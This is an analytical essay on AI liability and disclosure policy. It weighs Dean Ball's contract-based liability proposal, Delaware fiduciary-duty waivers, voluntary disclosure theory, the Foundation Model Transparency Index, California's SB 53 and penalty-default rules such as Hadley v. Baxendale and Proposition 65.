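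Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argued in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a February 2025 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that contracts should govern much of the liability that tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful injury) might otherwise govern. Software companies disclaim nearly all liability in their terms of service, and Ball doubts that this can last for AI. Judges, juries and scholars built modern American product liability with almost no legislation, and he expects them to extend it to AI developers, greatly harming innovation, unless someone offers a better system.

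He suggests that the parties to each commercial use of an AI agent should divide responsibility for foreseeable harm by contract, with AI systems estimating the risks and negotiating the terms. A developer might promise to cover a florist's losses generously and offer a hospital much less. In exchange for taking part, developers would receive protection from tort claims. Customers would know in advance what they would be paid if the model malfunctioned, whereas Ball compares the results of tort cases to those of a casino. (He has also proposed private certification in return for protection from lawsuits, which depends less on contracts.)

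If an audit is worth its cost for the hospital but not for the florist, a statute that treats them the same will be wrong for one of them. Separate contracts can be right for both, at least as far as harm to the florist and the hospital is concerned.

But Ball's proposal leaves room for much of what the frontier laws do. He says that his system probably would not cover catastrophic risks on its own, and gives the example of a drug company that accidentally causes a pandemic while doing research with an AI scientist. He would let lawmakers set minimum terms for the contracts, as they already do for insurance. He also thinks developers would have to meet minimum transparency requirements, since customers could not otherwise judge what they were agreeing to. SB 53's transparency reports are roughly this kind of requirement. Ball mainly objects to lawsuits over everyday harm, so a legislator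 could accept most of what he says and still keep safety frameworks and incident reports mandatory.

### Strangers sign nothing

A reader commenting on Ball's Hyperdimensional essay objected that proposals like SB 1047 mainly concern careless developers and injured third parties who have no contract with them. A bystander need not sign a contract, and the terms she would accept depend on what she could claim without one. The essay does allow for contracts that compensate third parties, but the developer and the customer would both save money by keeping that compensation low. A legislator could set a minimum, but choosing it would require much of the information about risk that the contracts were supposed to make unnecessary.

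The law has faced a similar question before. In the nineteenth century, as Lawfare recounts, people injured by a product could generally sue in tort only if they had a contract with its seller. The case that broke this rule, *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), concerned a driver who was hurt when a wheel collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, so he had no contract with the manufacturer. Ball's own account, Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, quotes a later ruling that a company's contractual limits on its liability were "immaterial" to a claim in strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness.

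Liability to strangers could in theory remove the need for a mandatory audit. If strangers could always recover their loss of 9, the developer and the customer would together bear the full loss of 10. They would keep the audit if it cost 4 and drop it if it cost 12, and legislators would not have to guess its cost. Calabresi and Melamed similarly recommend that, when nobody is certain whether a benefit is worth its cost to society, the cost should fall on whoever can best weigh the two. For a frontier model, that is usually the developer.

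This is the best form of the argument from the regulator's ignorance, but it works only if the developer actually pays for the harm. Suppose strangers recover only part of their losses of 9. The two companies will keep an audit that costs 4 only if they expect strangers to recover more than a third of those losses, because only then do the payments plus the customer's own loss of 1 exceed 4. A developer that pays for little of the harm has little reason to make the right decision, even if it knows everything about its model.

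Strangers may well recover less than a third of their losses. Critics of tort law are right that litigation is expensive for companies, but it is also expensive for victims. If 9,000 people lose $1,000 each, the total loss is $9 million, but few of them would hire a lawyer. In a real catastrophe, victims' losses would be large enough to justify suing, but they could exceed everything the developer owns. Even an article in The ALI Adviser that argues for a broader duty of care when AI models cause harm concedes that tort has "fundamental pathologies" as a way of governing AI, which better doctrine would not fix.

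Ball makes the related point that liability only weakly encourages companies to prevent very rare, very large disasters, because managers tend to put such risks out of their minds. He means this as a criticism of tort, but it seems to strengthen the case for duties that apply before anything has gone wrong, since a manager who ignores a remote lawsuit still has to meet a deadline for a report.

### Practices that go out of date

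Another worry is that writing today's safety practices into law will keep developers following them after better ones have appeared. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) accept most of the premises behind this worry. They assume that safety practices are still immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators lack expertise and information. They also warn that specific rules can encourage box-ticking. They still recommend that policymakers start with mandatory high-level principles, closely supervise how developers meet them, and add more specific rules over time. They do not propose letting developers opt out of the principles, because they also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest.

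How specific a duty is and whether it can be waived are separate choices. Suppose the audit costs 12 and prevents harm of 10, and the developer invents a test that costs 3 and prevents harm of 8. A statute that requires the audit wastes 2 and discourages the test. If the audit is waivable, the companies drop it and probably do nothing in its place, because most of the new test's benefit would go to third parties. A mandatory duty to reduce the risk by any effective method leads the developer to run the test, for a net gain to society of 5.

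One such duty would be to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developer chooses the methods but must persuade a reviewer who starts by assuming the system is unsafe. In its example, the limit is a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Because the limit is set on the outcome, it still applies when a particular test becomes obsolete.

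The drawback is that somebody has to judge the argument, which is harder than checking whether an audit took place. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics think they can create a false sense of security. A regulator that lacks the knowledge to write a good rule may also fail to spot a bad safety case. Schuett and colleagues still think that judging a company's practices is easier than writing good rules, and they want governments to build the necessary expertise urgently.

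Mandatory duties can also hurt strangers. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends using negligence law for general-purpose models, partly because it gives more weight to the benefits a risky activity brings to others. Suppose the audit costs the developer 4 but also delays a model that would have saved patients 7. The total loss is then 11, and a rule requiring the audit does more harm than good. A legislator should count the delay. But the developer and its customer bear neither the patients' loss nor most of the harm the audit prevents, so if they decided whether to waive the audit, they would reach a good decision for society only by luck.

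### What companies did when Delaware let them choose

Corporate law offers evidence of how companies use this kind of freedom. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, liable for approving its sale after a meeting of about two hours. The state legislature responded the next year with section 102(b)(7) of its corporation statute, which lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for carelessness. Such clauses soon became standard. They cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of law, so a director who knowingly let a developer break SB 53 would not be protected. Directors also still owe a duty of care, and a court can block a careless deal before it closes.

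The duty of loyalty remained mandatory until 2000, when Delaware let companies waive one part of it, the corporate opportunity doctrine, which forbids directors and officers from taking a business opportunity that belongs to the company without offering it to the company first. The doctrine had caused problems for start-ups with venture capitalists on their boards. *Contracting Out of the Fiduciary Duty of Loyalty* (Rauterberg and Talley, 2017) gives the example of Prosper Marketplace, an online lender whose four outside directors sat on the boards of at least 14 other companies, including another online marketplace. Without a waiver, a director who heard of a promising deal might have owed it to several companies at once.

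Rauterberg and Talley searched a copy of the Securities and Exchange Commission's database, covering filings from 1995 to early 2016, for language that looked like a waiver. The search returned 10,682 candidates. They and their assistants read a random 1,000 of these and found that 628, from 427 companies, did disclose waivers. They then trained a classifier on the results and ran it on the full set, where it identified 6,859 disclosures from 1,592 companies.

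The waivers were also broad. In the sample read by hand, about 36% of disclosures waived all corporate opportunities, and about another 48% waived all but a reserved class. Roughly half covered officers, who work for the company full time and have less need than a venture capitalist to serve several companies. The companies that adopted waivers had median assets of about $1.3 billion, against about $270 million in the standard database of public companies that Rauterberg and Talley used for comparison. They also tended to earn better returns on those assets, so they did not look like failing firms whose managers were enriching themselves.

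Rauterberg and Talley gauged investors' reactions by measuring how much share prices moved, after adjusting for the wider market, when a company first disclosed a waiver. Over four days the average gain was between about 1.5% and 1.75%, depending on the method. Over three or five days it was smaller and mostly hard to distinguish from chance. None of the averages was negative. The sample included only 81 companies, because many waivers are disclosed when a company first sells shares to the public and has too little trading history. Companies also tend to disclose waivers together with other news, such as a restructuring or a large new investor. Rauterberg and Talley reply that the waiver may be what makes the deal possible. That is plausible for some deals, but it can't be checked from the share price.

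Later evidence is less favourable. Fich, Harford and Tran (2023), in *Disloyal Managers and Shareholders’ Wealth*, studied the waiver laws that nine states passed at different times between 2000 and 2016. After a law passed, public companies spent less on research and development and produced fewer and less valuable patents. Inventors left at unusually high rates, and the most talented moved to start-ups. Accounting returns worsened at large companies and improved at small ones.

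The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Rauterberg and Talley measured a few days of trading in companies that chose a waiver, and found the largest gains among those with assets below $1 billion. Fich and colleagues followed companies for longer and included those where managers and inventors had only gained a new temptation. Legislators meant to help small firms raise money but wrote the laws to cover firms of every size. The Delaware-style laws seem to have done harm at large companies, a group that includes the large frontier developers.

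### How far shareholders resemble the public

Shareholders are in a much better position to consent than strangers. They chose to invest, they can sell, and they can pay less for shares in a company whose directors owe them weaker duties. About 80% of the disclosures that Rauterberg and Talley read by hand concerned a waiver in a company's charter, which usually takes a shareholder vote to change. The law also distinguishes degrees of consent among shareholders. In 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery considered whether a claim for disloyalty was "too big to waive", and observed that shareholders can give up more by private agreement than a company can impose on them through its charter. Members of the public who might die in a catastrophe have not signed a waiver or voted on one.

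Share prices also don't measure the public's losses. In the example of the audit that costs 4, an investor who heard that the customer had waived it would value the developer at 2 more than before. A study of the share price would detect that gain but not the 9 that strangers had lost. Rauterberg and Talley raise a version of this problem themselves. Private equity and venture capital firms often own stakes in competing companies, and waivers could help those companies divide up business instead of competing for it. Investors would then gain at the expense of the companies' customers, whose losses the share price would not reflect.

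The figures on uptake are more useful to a legislator, because they show what companies do when they are free to opt out of a duty. Many opt out, and in broad terms, but not at once. Disclosures of waivers were rare until about 2003, and some lawyers at the time thought that few companies were interested. From 2004 the number grew roughly exponentially, and it passed 1,000 a year by 2014. If a state made a safety duty waivable and saw few opt-outs in the first three years, that would therefore be weak evidence that developers meant to keep it. But Rauterberg and Talley caution against generalising even to other parts of the duty of loyalty, since companies may have been escaping an unusually vague doctrine that invited lawsuits. Some developers might also object that a duty to prevent "unreasonable" risk is vague and invites lawsuits.

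In Delaware, it also matters who approves a waiver. Rauterberg and Talley note that courts defer to a board's decision to grant one only if the people deciding are independent of the person who benefits. A developer that exempted itself from a safety duty could not meet that condition. Somebody else would have to agree on the public's behalf, and the only obvious candidate is a government body.

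## Would developers disclose enough if disclosure were optional?

A safe developer has a reason to publish its test results even when no law requires it, because customers who see no results may assume it is dangerous. If that reason is strong enough, hardly any developers will opt out of disclosure, so a legislator can let them. Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), worked out when it happens.

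Suppose every developer knows its model's safety score from testing, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers will pay $1 a month for each point of safety they expect. If no developer publishes its score, customers assume the average and pay $50. The developer with a score of 100 then publishes its results and charges $100. This slightly lowers the average among the silent developers, so the developer with a 99 has slightly more reason to publish, and then the one with a 98. The best of the silent developers always scores above the silent average, so it always gains by publishing. The process ends when customers take silence to mean a score of zero.

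If developers disclosed enough voluntarily, a duty to disclose would be pointless. A ban on lying would still be useful, because voluntary disclosure works only if customers can believe what they read. SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk could serve this purpose without any duty to publish.

### Costs and doubts

Suppose that publishing a report on its tests costs a developer $10 per customer. Most of that cost would come from what the report reveals, rather than from writing it. The report may give away trade secrets, provide evidence to someone who later sues the developer, or show a criminal what the model can do.

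A developer with a threshold score of *t* is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Everyone below *t* stays silent, so the silent developers score *t*/2 on average, and customers pay them that much. The developer at *t* would get *t* − 10 by publishing, and setting this equal to *t*/2 gives *t* = 20. A developer with a score of 30 publishes, because it keeps $20 instead of the $10 it would get by staying silent. One with a score of 15 would keep only $5 by publishing, so it stays silent. If publishing cost $50, the threshold would reach 100 and nobody would publish.

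A legislator might be content with the threshold of 20, since the developers that stay silent are the ones to worry about. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) describes a more troublesome case, in which outsiders do not know whether a firm has any information to disclose.

Let publishing be free again, but suppose customers think there is only a 50% chance that a developer has tested its model. Picture 200 developers, of which 100 have tested. The untested ones have nothing to publish, and their models would score 50 on average. A developer with a bad result can hide among them. If the tested developers below *t* hide, there are *t* of them, with an average score of *t*/2. The average of the whole silent group is then

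(100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2) / (100 + *t*).

A developer at the threshold is indifferent if this average equals its own score, *t*. Multiplying out gives *t*² + 200*t* = 10,000, so *t* is about 41.4. A developer that knows its model scores 5 can therefore charge $41 without disclosing, the same as a developer that never checked its model's score.

The threshold falls to about 24 if customers think 90% of developers have tested, and to about 9 if they think 99% have. Convincing the public that every developer tests its models would therefore do much of what a duty to publish results is meant to do.

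### Safety that customers do not buy

Both calculations assume that customers pay for all of a model's safety. In the earlier audit example, the customer bore only 1 of the 10 in expected harm, and strangers bore the rest. Suppose customers therefore pay 10 cents for each point instead of $1. If no developer publishes its score, customers pay $5. A developer with a perfect score could charge $10 by publishing it, but publishing costs $10 and raises the price by only $5, so even that developer would not publish.

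| Situation | Who stays silent | Price of a silent developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing is free and every developer has tested | Nobody with a score above 0 | $0 |
| Publishing costs $10 | Scores below 20 | $10 |
| Publishing is free, but customers see a 50% chance of testing | Untested developers, and tested ones below about 41 | About $41 |
| Publishing costs $10 and customers pay for a tenth of the safety | Everyone | $5 |

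The last row is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. In that row, the safest developers disclose no more than the least safe, so customers can't learn anything about a developer's safety from its failure to disclose. The safest developers would start to disclose only if the price reflected more than a fifth of the value of their safety.

Liability could raise that share. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety documentation is in developers' own interest. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, which can be stricter than what was common. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although many tugs had none. A developer could not excuse poor safety practices by showing that its competitors did the same, and a good record might help its defence. The paper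 also cites research on nuclear power which found that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly consider how well an operator is run, not just whether it complies with regulations.

But Kierans and colleagues also describe frontier developers as often highly opaque, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that openness already benefits them. Developers may have overlooked the benefit. They may also recognize that a detailed record of known risks is as useful to people suing them as it is to their own defense.

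### What developers publish when they have a choice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures that track AI companies' disclosure over time. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check each company's disclosures about its flagship model against 100 indicators and award one point for each indicator satisfied. The current indicators include how much computing power the final training run used, which outsiders evaluated the model before release, and the company's policy on suing researchers who test the model in good faith.

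| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies; researchers compiled the other six | 41 | 95 |

The third edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it. That edition predates SB 53's entry into force, so it mostly shows what companies disclose when no American law requires it.

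The rise in 2024 came largely from the change of method. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) recounts that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators once the researchers asked them for reports. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. If customers had been treating silence as bad news, the companies would have had reason to publish these facts before anyone asked. The companies also cannot have had much to lose by revealing them, since a request from some academics was enough.

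The drop in the average score from 58 to 41 in 2025 is harder to interpret. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, explains that the researchers added new indicators and raised the bar for several others. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had said that later editions would revise the indicators as the industry changed. The researchers also scored xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and both got 14. The drop therefore does not mean that the average company disclosed 17 fewer facts.

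Some of the decline is still probably real. Among companies in both editions, Meta fell by 29 points, Mistral by 37, OpenAI by 14, and Google, Anthropic and Amazon by smaller amounts. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. Stricter indicators would lower every company's score but would not necessarily reverse the order. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the top three in 2025, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

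If unravelling were at work, the most open company would put pressure on the next. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, but the second- and third-placed companies scored lower than their counterparts in 2024. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one. Stanford University (2025) attributes the differences between companies to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. Unravelling is an industry-wide incentive, so on this reading it is weak or absent.

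The topics companies disclose fit the theory better than the amount they disclose. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) found that companies scored best on user interfaces, capabilities and basic facts about the model, and noted that publishing these helps to win customers. In 2025, companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business buyers ask more questions. Companies said least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Describing training data can be expensive when copyright holders are suing, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A model's effects on society mostly interest people who are not buying it.

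Disclosure of test results falls somewhere in between. Companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' risks, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company in 2025 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which matters because a model can do well on questions that were in its training data. As in Dye's model, an outsider can't tell whether a developer measured the overlap and withheld a bad result or never measured it.

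The index counts disclosures and does not measure safety. A developer loses a point for keeping its water consumption secret, though that figure doesn't help anyone judge whether a model could help build a weapon. A low total is therefore weak evidence about catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index addresses that risk more directly. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the latest edition of the AI Safety Index gave no company more than a C+.

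### Reports that came late or not at all

The timing of disclosure also matters, and some developers have released models before documenting them. In March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published the model card (a document describing a model's tests and limits) about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without an equivalent document, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. All three companies kept selling access in the meantime, so the lack of documentation does not seem to have cost them much business.

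SB 53 now removes most of this discretion. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A model card counts if it contains the required information. The act has no specific exemption for experimental releases, though a developer might argue that it released a preview mainly for evaluation, which does not count as deployment. That argument would be weak if subscribers were using the preview for ordinary work. Whether a model is a frontier model depends on its training compute, regardless of what the developer calls it.

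The California Legislature gave its reason in finding (l) of the act, which states that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It wanted reporting to be standardised and objective as well as mandatory. Standardisation addresses a problem absent from the unravelling example, in which every developer publishes the same kind of score. In practice, each developer chooses its own tests, so a customer who sees two favourable reports based on different tests still cannot rank the models.

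The legislature's finding is a political judgment, and it rests on narrower evidence than it may seem. In the act's findings, the legislature credits a working group that the governor had convened. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025), described "systemic opacity in key areas" and recommended that policy start with requirements to publish. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, also leads the transparency index, and several other people worked on both. The index, the report and the finding are therefore not fully independent evidence. None of them shows that a mandate would produce better information, so the record of securities law is useful.

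### When share issuers lost the choice

From 1934, American law required companies listed on a stock exchange to publish regular financial information. Companies whose shares traded over the counter, through dealers instead of an exchange, could mostly choose what to disclose until Congress extended the requirements to the larger ones in 1964. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) used this change to test whether investors valued disclosure that companies had not chosen to provide, in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*.

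Shares in the most affected companies gained about 3.5%, after adjustment for the wider market, in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply. From the first proposal until the law took effect, the shares gained between 11.5% and 22.1% relative to listed companies, which the law had already covered. The longer period captures investors' expectations better, but it also gives unrelated events more time to affect prices.

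If voluntary disclosure had been enough, requiring disclosure should not have raised these companies' value. One explanation is that managers decide what to publish, and some of them benefit when shareholders know less. Greenstone and colleagues could not determine how much of the gain was simply a transfer from insiders to other shareholders. Another possibility is that a company can publish good results this year but can't easily commit to publishing bad ones next year unless a statute requires it.

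A later reform shows the costs more clearly. In 1999, the body that regulated American securities dealers adopted an "eligibility rule" for the OTC Bulletin Board, a quotation system for over-the-counter shares. *Will More Sunlight Fade the Pink Sheets?* (2006) explains that the rule required most companies on the board to file reports with the SEC. Companies that did not want to file had to leave, usually for the Pink Sheets, a rival system with looser requirements.

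*Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (Bushee and Leuz, 2005) studies a rule that required companies on the OTC Bulletin Board to file reports with the SEC. It compares companies that left the board, companies that began to file, and companies that had already been filing. The burden of filing forced smaller companies off the board. Shares of companies that began to file became significantly more liquid, meaning easier to trade without moving the price. Companies that had already been filing also had positive returns and a permanent increase in liquidity, though the rule had not changed their duties.

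That last result bears most directly on unravelling. If investors had already judged each silent company correctly, the disclosing companies would have gained little when a silent one left the board or began to disclose. Bushee and Leuz read the gain as a sign that disclosure rules benefit companies other than the one disclosing. Investors may have distrusted the whole board because some of its companies published nothing, or they may have found each set of accounts easier to interpret once they could compare it with others. In either case, a company deciding whether to disclose would have ignored the benefit to other companies.

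The companies that left kept selling shares to the public. *The Twilight Zone* (Brüggemann, Kaul and colleagues, 2013) examined more than 10,000 over-the-counter stocks under various disclosure regimes. A summary of the study, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Twilight Zone* (2017), reports that liquidity was lower and the risk of a price crash higher on the Pink Sheets than on the more regulated Bulletin Board, and that both were worse again on the Grey Market, the least regulated of the three. Because weak companies may choose loosely regulated markets, the study also looked at companies that changed markets or SEC filing status, and found further evidence that regulation mattered. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *When Disclosure Pays*, public over-the-counter trading was not directly tied to periodic disclosure until a recent amendment to an SEC rule.

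### From shareholders to strangers

Shareholders can press a secretive company to disclose more by paying less for its shares, yet many companies stayed silent until the law changed. Strangers whom a model might harm can't press its developer this way, so voluntary disclosure should work worse for AI safety than it did for shares. This strengthens the argument for a mandate, but share prices could not confirm that argument, because a report revealing a serious danger in a model would probably lower them.

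AI safety is also harder to report on than profits. By 1964, accountants had agreed on much about how to measure profits, but there is no comparable agreement on how to measure whether a model could escape its developer's control. A law can therefore require every developer to publish reports without making those reports comparable. This is probably the best objection to relying on the securities studies, and it limits how much anyone can learn from California's reports until the tests improve.

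The burden on small companies is less of a concern under SB 53 than it was on the Bulletin Board. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report for each new model, but the report covers little more than a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Only large frontier developers must also summarise their risk assessments.

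Some information about AI, unlike a balance sheet, is dangerous to publish. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a biological weapon could help others do the same. SB 53 therefore lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Under Dye's model, a visible redaction is better than silence because readers at least learn that the developer has something to withhold.

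A duty to publish test results can also discourage a developer from testing. In Dye's example, suppose the law required every developer that tests its model to publish the score. Customers would then infer that a silent developer had not tested, and would pay it the average of $50. A developer that tested would also receive $50 on average, so it would not pay anything for the test. With voluntary disclosure, it could publish a good score and hide a bad one. Its average income would be about $59 if it tested and $41 if it did not, so it would pay up to about $17 for the test.

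The example leaves out the main benefit of testing, which is that the developer can fix what it finds. But it suggests that a duty to publish needs to be paired with a duty to test. SB 53 only partly imposes a duty to test, because large developers mostly decide for themselves, in their own frameworks, which tests to run. A penalty default would instead penalize silence enough that developers would rather test their models and publish the results.

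## Can an unattractive default make developers reveal what they know?

An unattractive default can make developers reveal what they know if safe developers can opt out of it much more easily than dangerous ones. Ayres and Gertner named such rules "penalty defaults". *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen 2006) retells their main example, the 1854 English case *Hadley v. Baxendale*. A carrier was late delivering a new crankshaft that a miller needed to run his mill, and the miller sued for his lost profits. The court held that a carrier is liable for such losses only if it knew of the special circumstances that would cause them.

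Suppose a carrier delivers one parcel in ten late. A delay costs most senders $10, but one sender in twenty runs a mill and would lose $200. For an extra $5, the carrier can make sure a parcel arrives on time. The expected loss from delay is $1 for an ordinary sender and $20 for a miller, so on-time delivery is worth the extra $5 only for the miller.

If the carrier had to pay every loss in full, the miller would keep quiet about the mill, because he would be covered anyway and a carrier that knew would charge him more. The carrier couldn't pick out his parcel, so it would expect to lose about $2 on each one and would hurry none of them. Under the *Hadley* rule, a silent miller recovers only the ordinary $10 and bears $19 of the expected loss himself, so he does better to tell the carrier about the mill and pay $5 for punctual delivery.

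### Two to leave, eight to stay

Now suppose a law puts every frontier developer under a regime that costs it $8 million a year. State inspectors test each model before release, and the developer waits for the results. A developer may leave the regime by filing evidence that its models pass a test set out in the law. The evidence costs a low-risk developer $2 million a year and a high-risk developer $15 million, because the high-risk developer's models would fail until it rebuilt them.

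The low-risk developer saves 6 by filing. The high-risk developer would lose 7 by filing, so it stays with the default. The regulator could not tell the two apart before, but now it can do so from their choices and send its inspectors to the high-risk one.

| Cost of the default | Cost of passing (low-risk, high-risk) | Who leaves | What the choice reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2, 15 | The low-risk developer | Which developer is which |
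| 1 | 2, 15 | Nobody | Nothing |
| 20 | 2, 15 | Both | Nothing |
| 8 | 2, 3 (by faking) | Both | Nothing |

The default therefore has to cost between 2 and 15. If it costs 1, even a safe developer would accept it rather than prepare the evidence. If it costs 20, both developers file. Whether that is a failure depends on how the high-risk developer spends its 15. If it rebuilds its models and they become safe, the public gets safety instead of information, and may well prefer it. If it hires consultants to get the same models to pass, it has wasted the money and nobody is safer.

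Faking does more damage. If a high-risk developer can produce convincing false evidence for 3, it saves 5 by doing so, and everyone files. Only a default costing between 2 and 3 would still separate the two developers, and a legislator who has to guess these costs is unlikely to set one in that range. Fines for false evidence can widen the range, but the expected fine must exceed the 5 that the developer saves. If investigators catch one fake in five, the fine has to be more than 25. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which in this example would not deter even a developer that was certain to be caught.

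The default also has to protect people, because developers of dangerous models stay under it. If the 8 were only a tax, the regulator would learn which models were dangerous but have no way to make them safer.

A penalty default can also encourage testing, which a plain duty to publish results may discourage. Suppose a developer does not know whether its models are safe and thinks the chances are even. If it does nothing, it pays 8. If it first runs a private check, it pays 2 if the models prove safe and 8 if they don't, or 5 on average, so the check is worth up to 3 to it.

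### Why a developer might stay silent anyway

The *Hadley* example assumed that the miller gained by speaking. In *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, Adler objected that the usual theory treats the damage from a broken contract as certain when it is a matter of chance, and that a party may then have reason to conceal what it knows even under a penalty default. Ayres and Gertner (1999) replied in *Majoritarian vs. Minoritarian Defaults* that this makes it harder to force parties to reveal information in some cases, but is not an argument for defaults that give most parties the term they would have chosen. They agreed that a default's effect depends on the mix of parties, the cost of transacting and each side's bargaining power.

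A low-risk AI developer can also have a disaster by chance. If it has filed evidence, it has probably put in writing that the risk was small but above zero, and the victims' lawyers will read that document. Suppose the developer estimates the cost of this legal exposure at 7. Filing evidence now costs it 9 in total, so it stays in the default alongside the dangerous developers. The legislator could raise the cost of the default or keep the filing confidential, but the public would learn nothing from a confidential filing.

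Competition can also weaken a penalty. Courts often read an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, which in theory should push insurers to explain their terms. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman 2013) argues that insurers are indifferent to such a penalty as long as their competitors bear it equally and buyers end up paying for it. AI developers could likewise add the 8 to their prices. But this is harder in the model because one developer can leave the default without the others and then undercut them by up to 6. A delay before release is also difficult to pass on to customers, who may buy from a rival that released first.

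### Posner's denial and Ayres's reply

Some contract scholars doubt that judges have ever used penalty defaults. *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (Posner, 2006) makes this claim, and *Hadley* shows why it is hard to dismiss. In the example, nineteen senders out of twenty lose only $10 from a delay. They would probably choose limited liability, because it spares them from sharing the cost of the miller's risk. A judge could therefore reach the same rule either by giving most people the term they would have agreed on or by trying to make millers disclose their risk. Ayres and Gertner define a penalty default as one deliberately set at something the parties would not want, but most senders seem to want limited liability.

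Ayres (2006), in *Ya-Huh*, answered in the same issue of the law review that penalty defaults exist and should exist. He also replied to the economist Eric Maskin, whose article in Florida State University Law Review's *Volume 33, Number 3* (2006) examines whether theory gives any reason to want such rules, leaving aside what the law does.

The historical dispute is hard to settle because the outcome in *Hadley* fits both readings. It matters much less to a legislator, who can set a harsh default on purpose and say so in the statute. Also, Posner's claim concerns contract law, while the better evidence on whether harsh defaults produce information comes from environmental regulation.

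### Proposition 65 and the cheap way out

Karkkainen uses the term "regulatory penalty default" for a harsh requirement that a firm can escape by offering the regulator an acceptable alternative. To win approval, the firm has to disclose what it knows and sometimes find out things that nobody knew. Ordinary regulation can have the opposite effect. Wagner (2004) argues in *Commons Ignorance* that environmental laws mostly fail to make firms assess the harm they may cause, and then impose more regulation on the firms that do, which gives firms good reason to remain silent.

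Proposition 65, which California voters adopted in 1986, requires a business to give a "clear and reasonable warning" before exposing anyone to a chemical on the state's list of carcinogens and reproductive toxins. A business that fails to warn can face a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and both public prosecutors and private citizens can sue. The business is not liable if it proves that the exposure poses no significant risk. For a carcinogen, the regulations define this as no more than one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime.

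The default is harsh because the defendant bears the burden of proof. In one case, plaintiffs sued dentists for failing to warn patients about mercury in their fillings. They offered no evidence that the fillings did any harm, and the court held that they didn't have to, because the dentists had to prove there was no significant risk. A factory is in a worse position than a dentist, since it may not know who breathes its emissions or whether a jury will think its newspaper notice reached them.

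The state can relieve this uncertainty by setting a numerical exposure level for a chemical, below which a business has no duty to warn. Companies that would normally fight a new standard therefore had a reason to help write it, and to supply or generate the toxicity data it required. California set nearly 300 such levels, faster and more cheaply than regulators usually do. By one count that Karkkainen cites, none faced a legal challenge.

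Exposure seems to have fallen as well. Manufacturers removed lead from taps, crystal glasses and the foil on wine bottles. Between 1988 and 1997, air emissions of the listed carcinogens fell by 85% in California and by 50% nationally. That comparison comes from David Roe, who helped write Proposition 65. Other rules were also changing in those years, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the law.

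The warnings worked less well. A business can also comply by posting one, and warnings became so common in California that they revealed little about any particular risk. In the model's terms, getting below the numerical level is informative because it costs a clean factory little and a dirty one a lot. A label costs about the same whatever the risk, so a shopper who sees one can't tell whether the maker measured a danger or only wanted to avoid a lawsuit. Where shoppers avoided labelled products, makers lost sales and some changed their recipes. A warning sign on a factory fence doesn't drive away customers, and Karkkainen thinks factories responded mainly to the fear of litigation over inadequate warnings.

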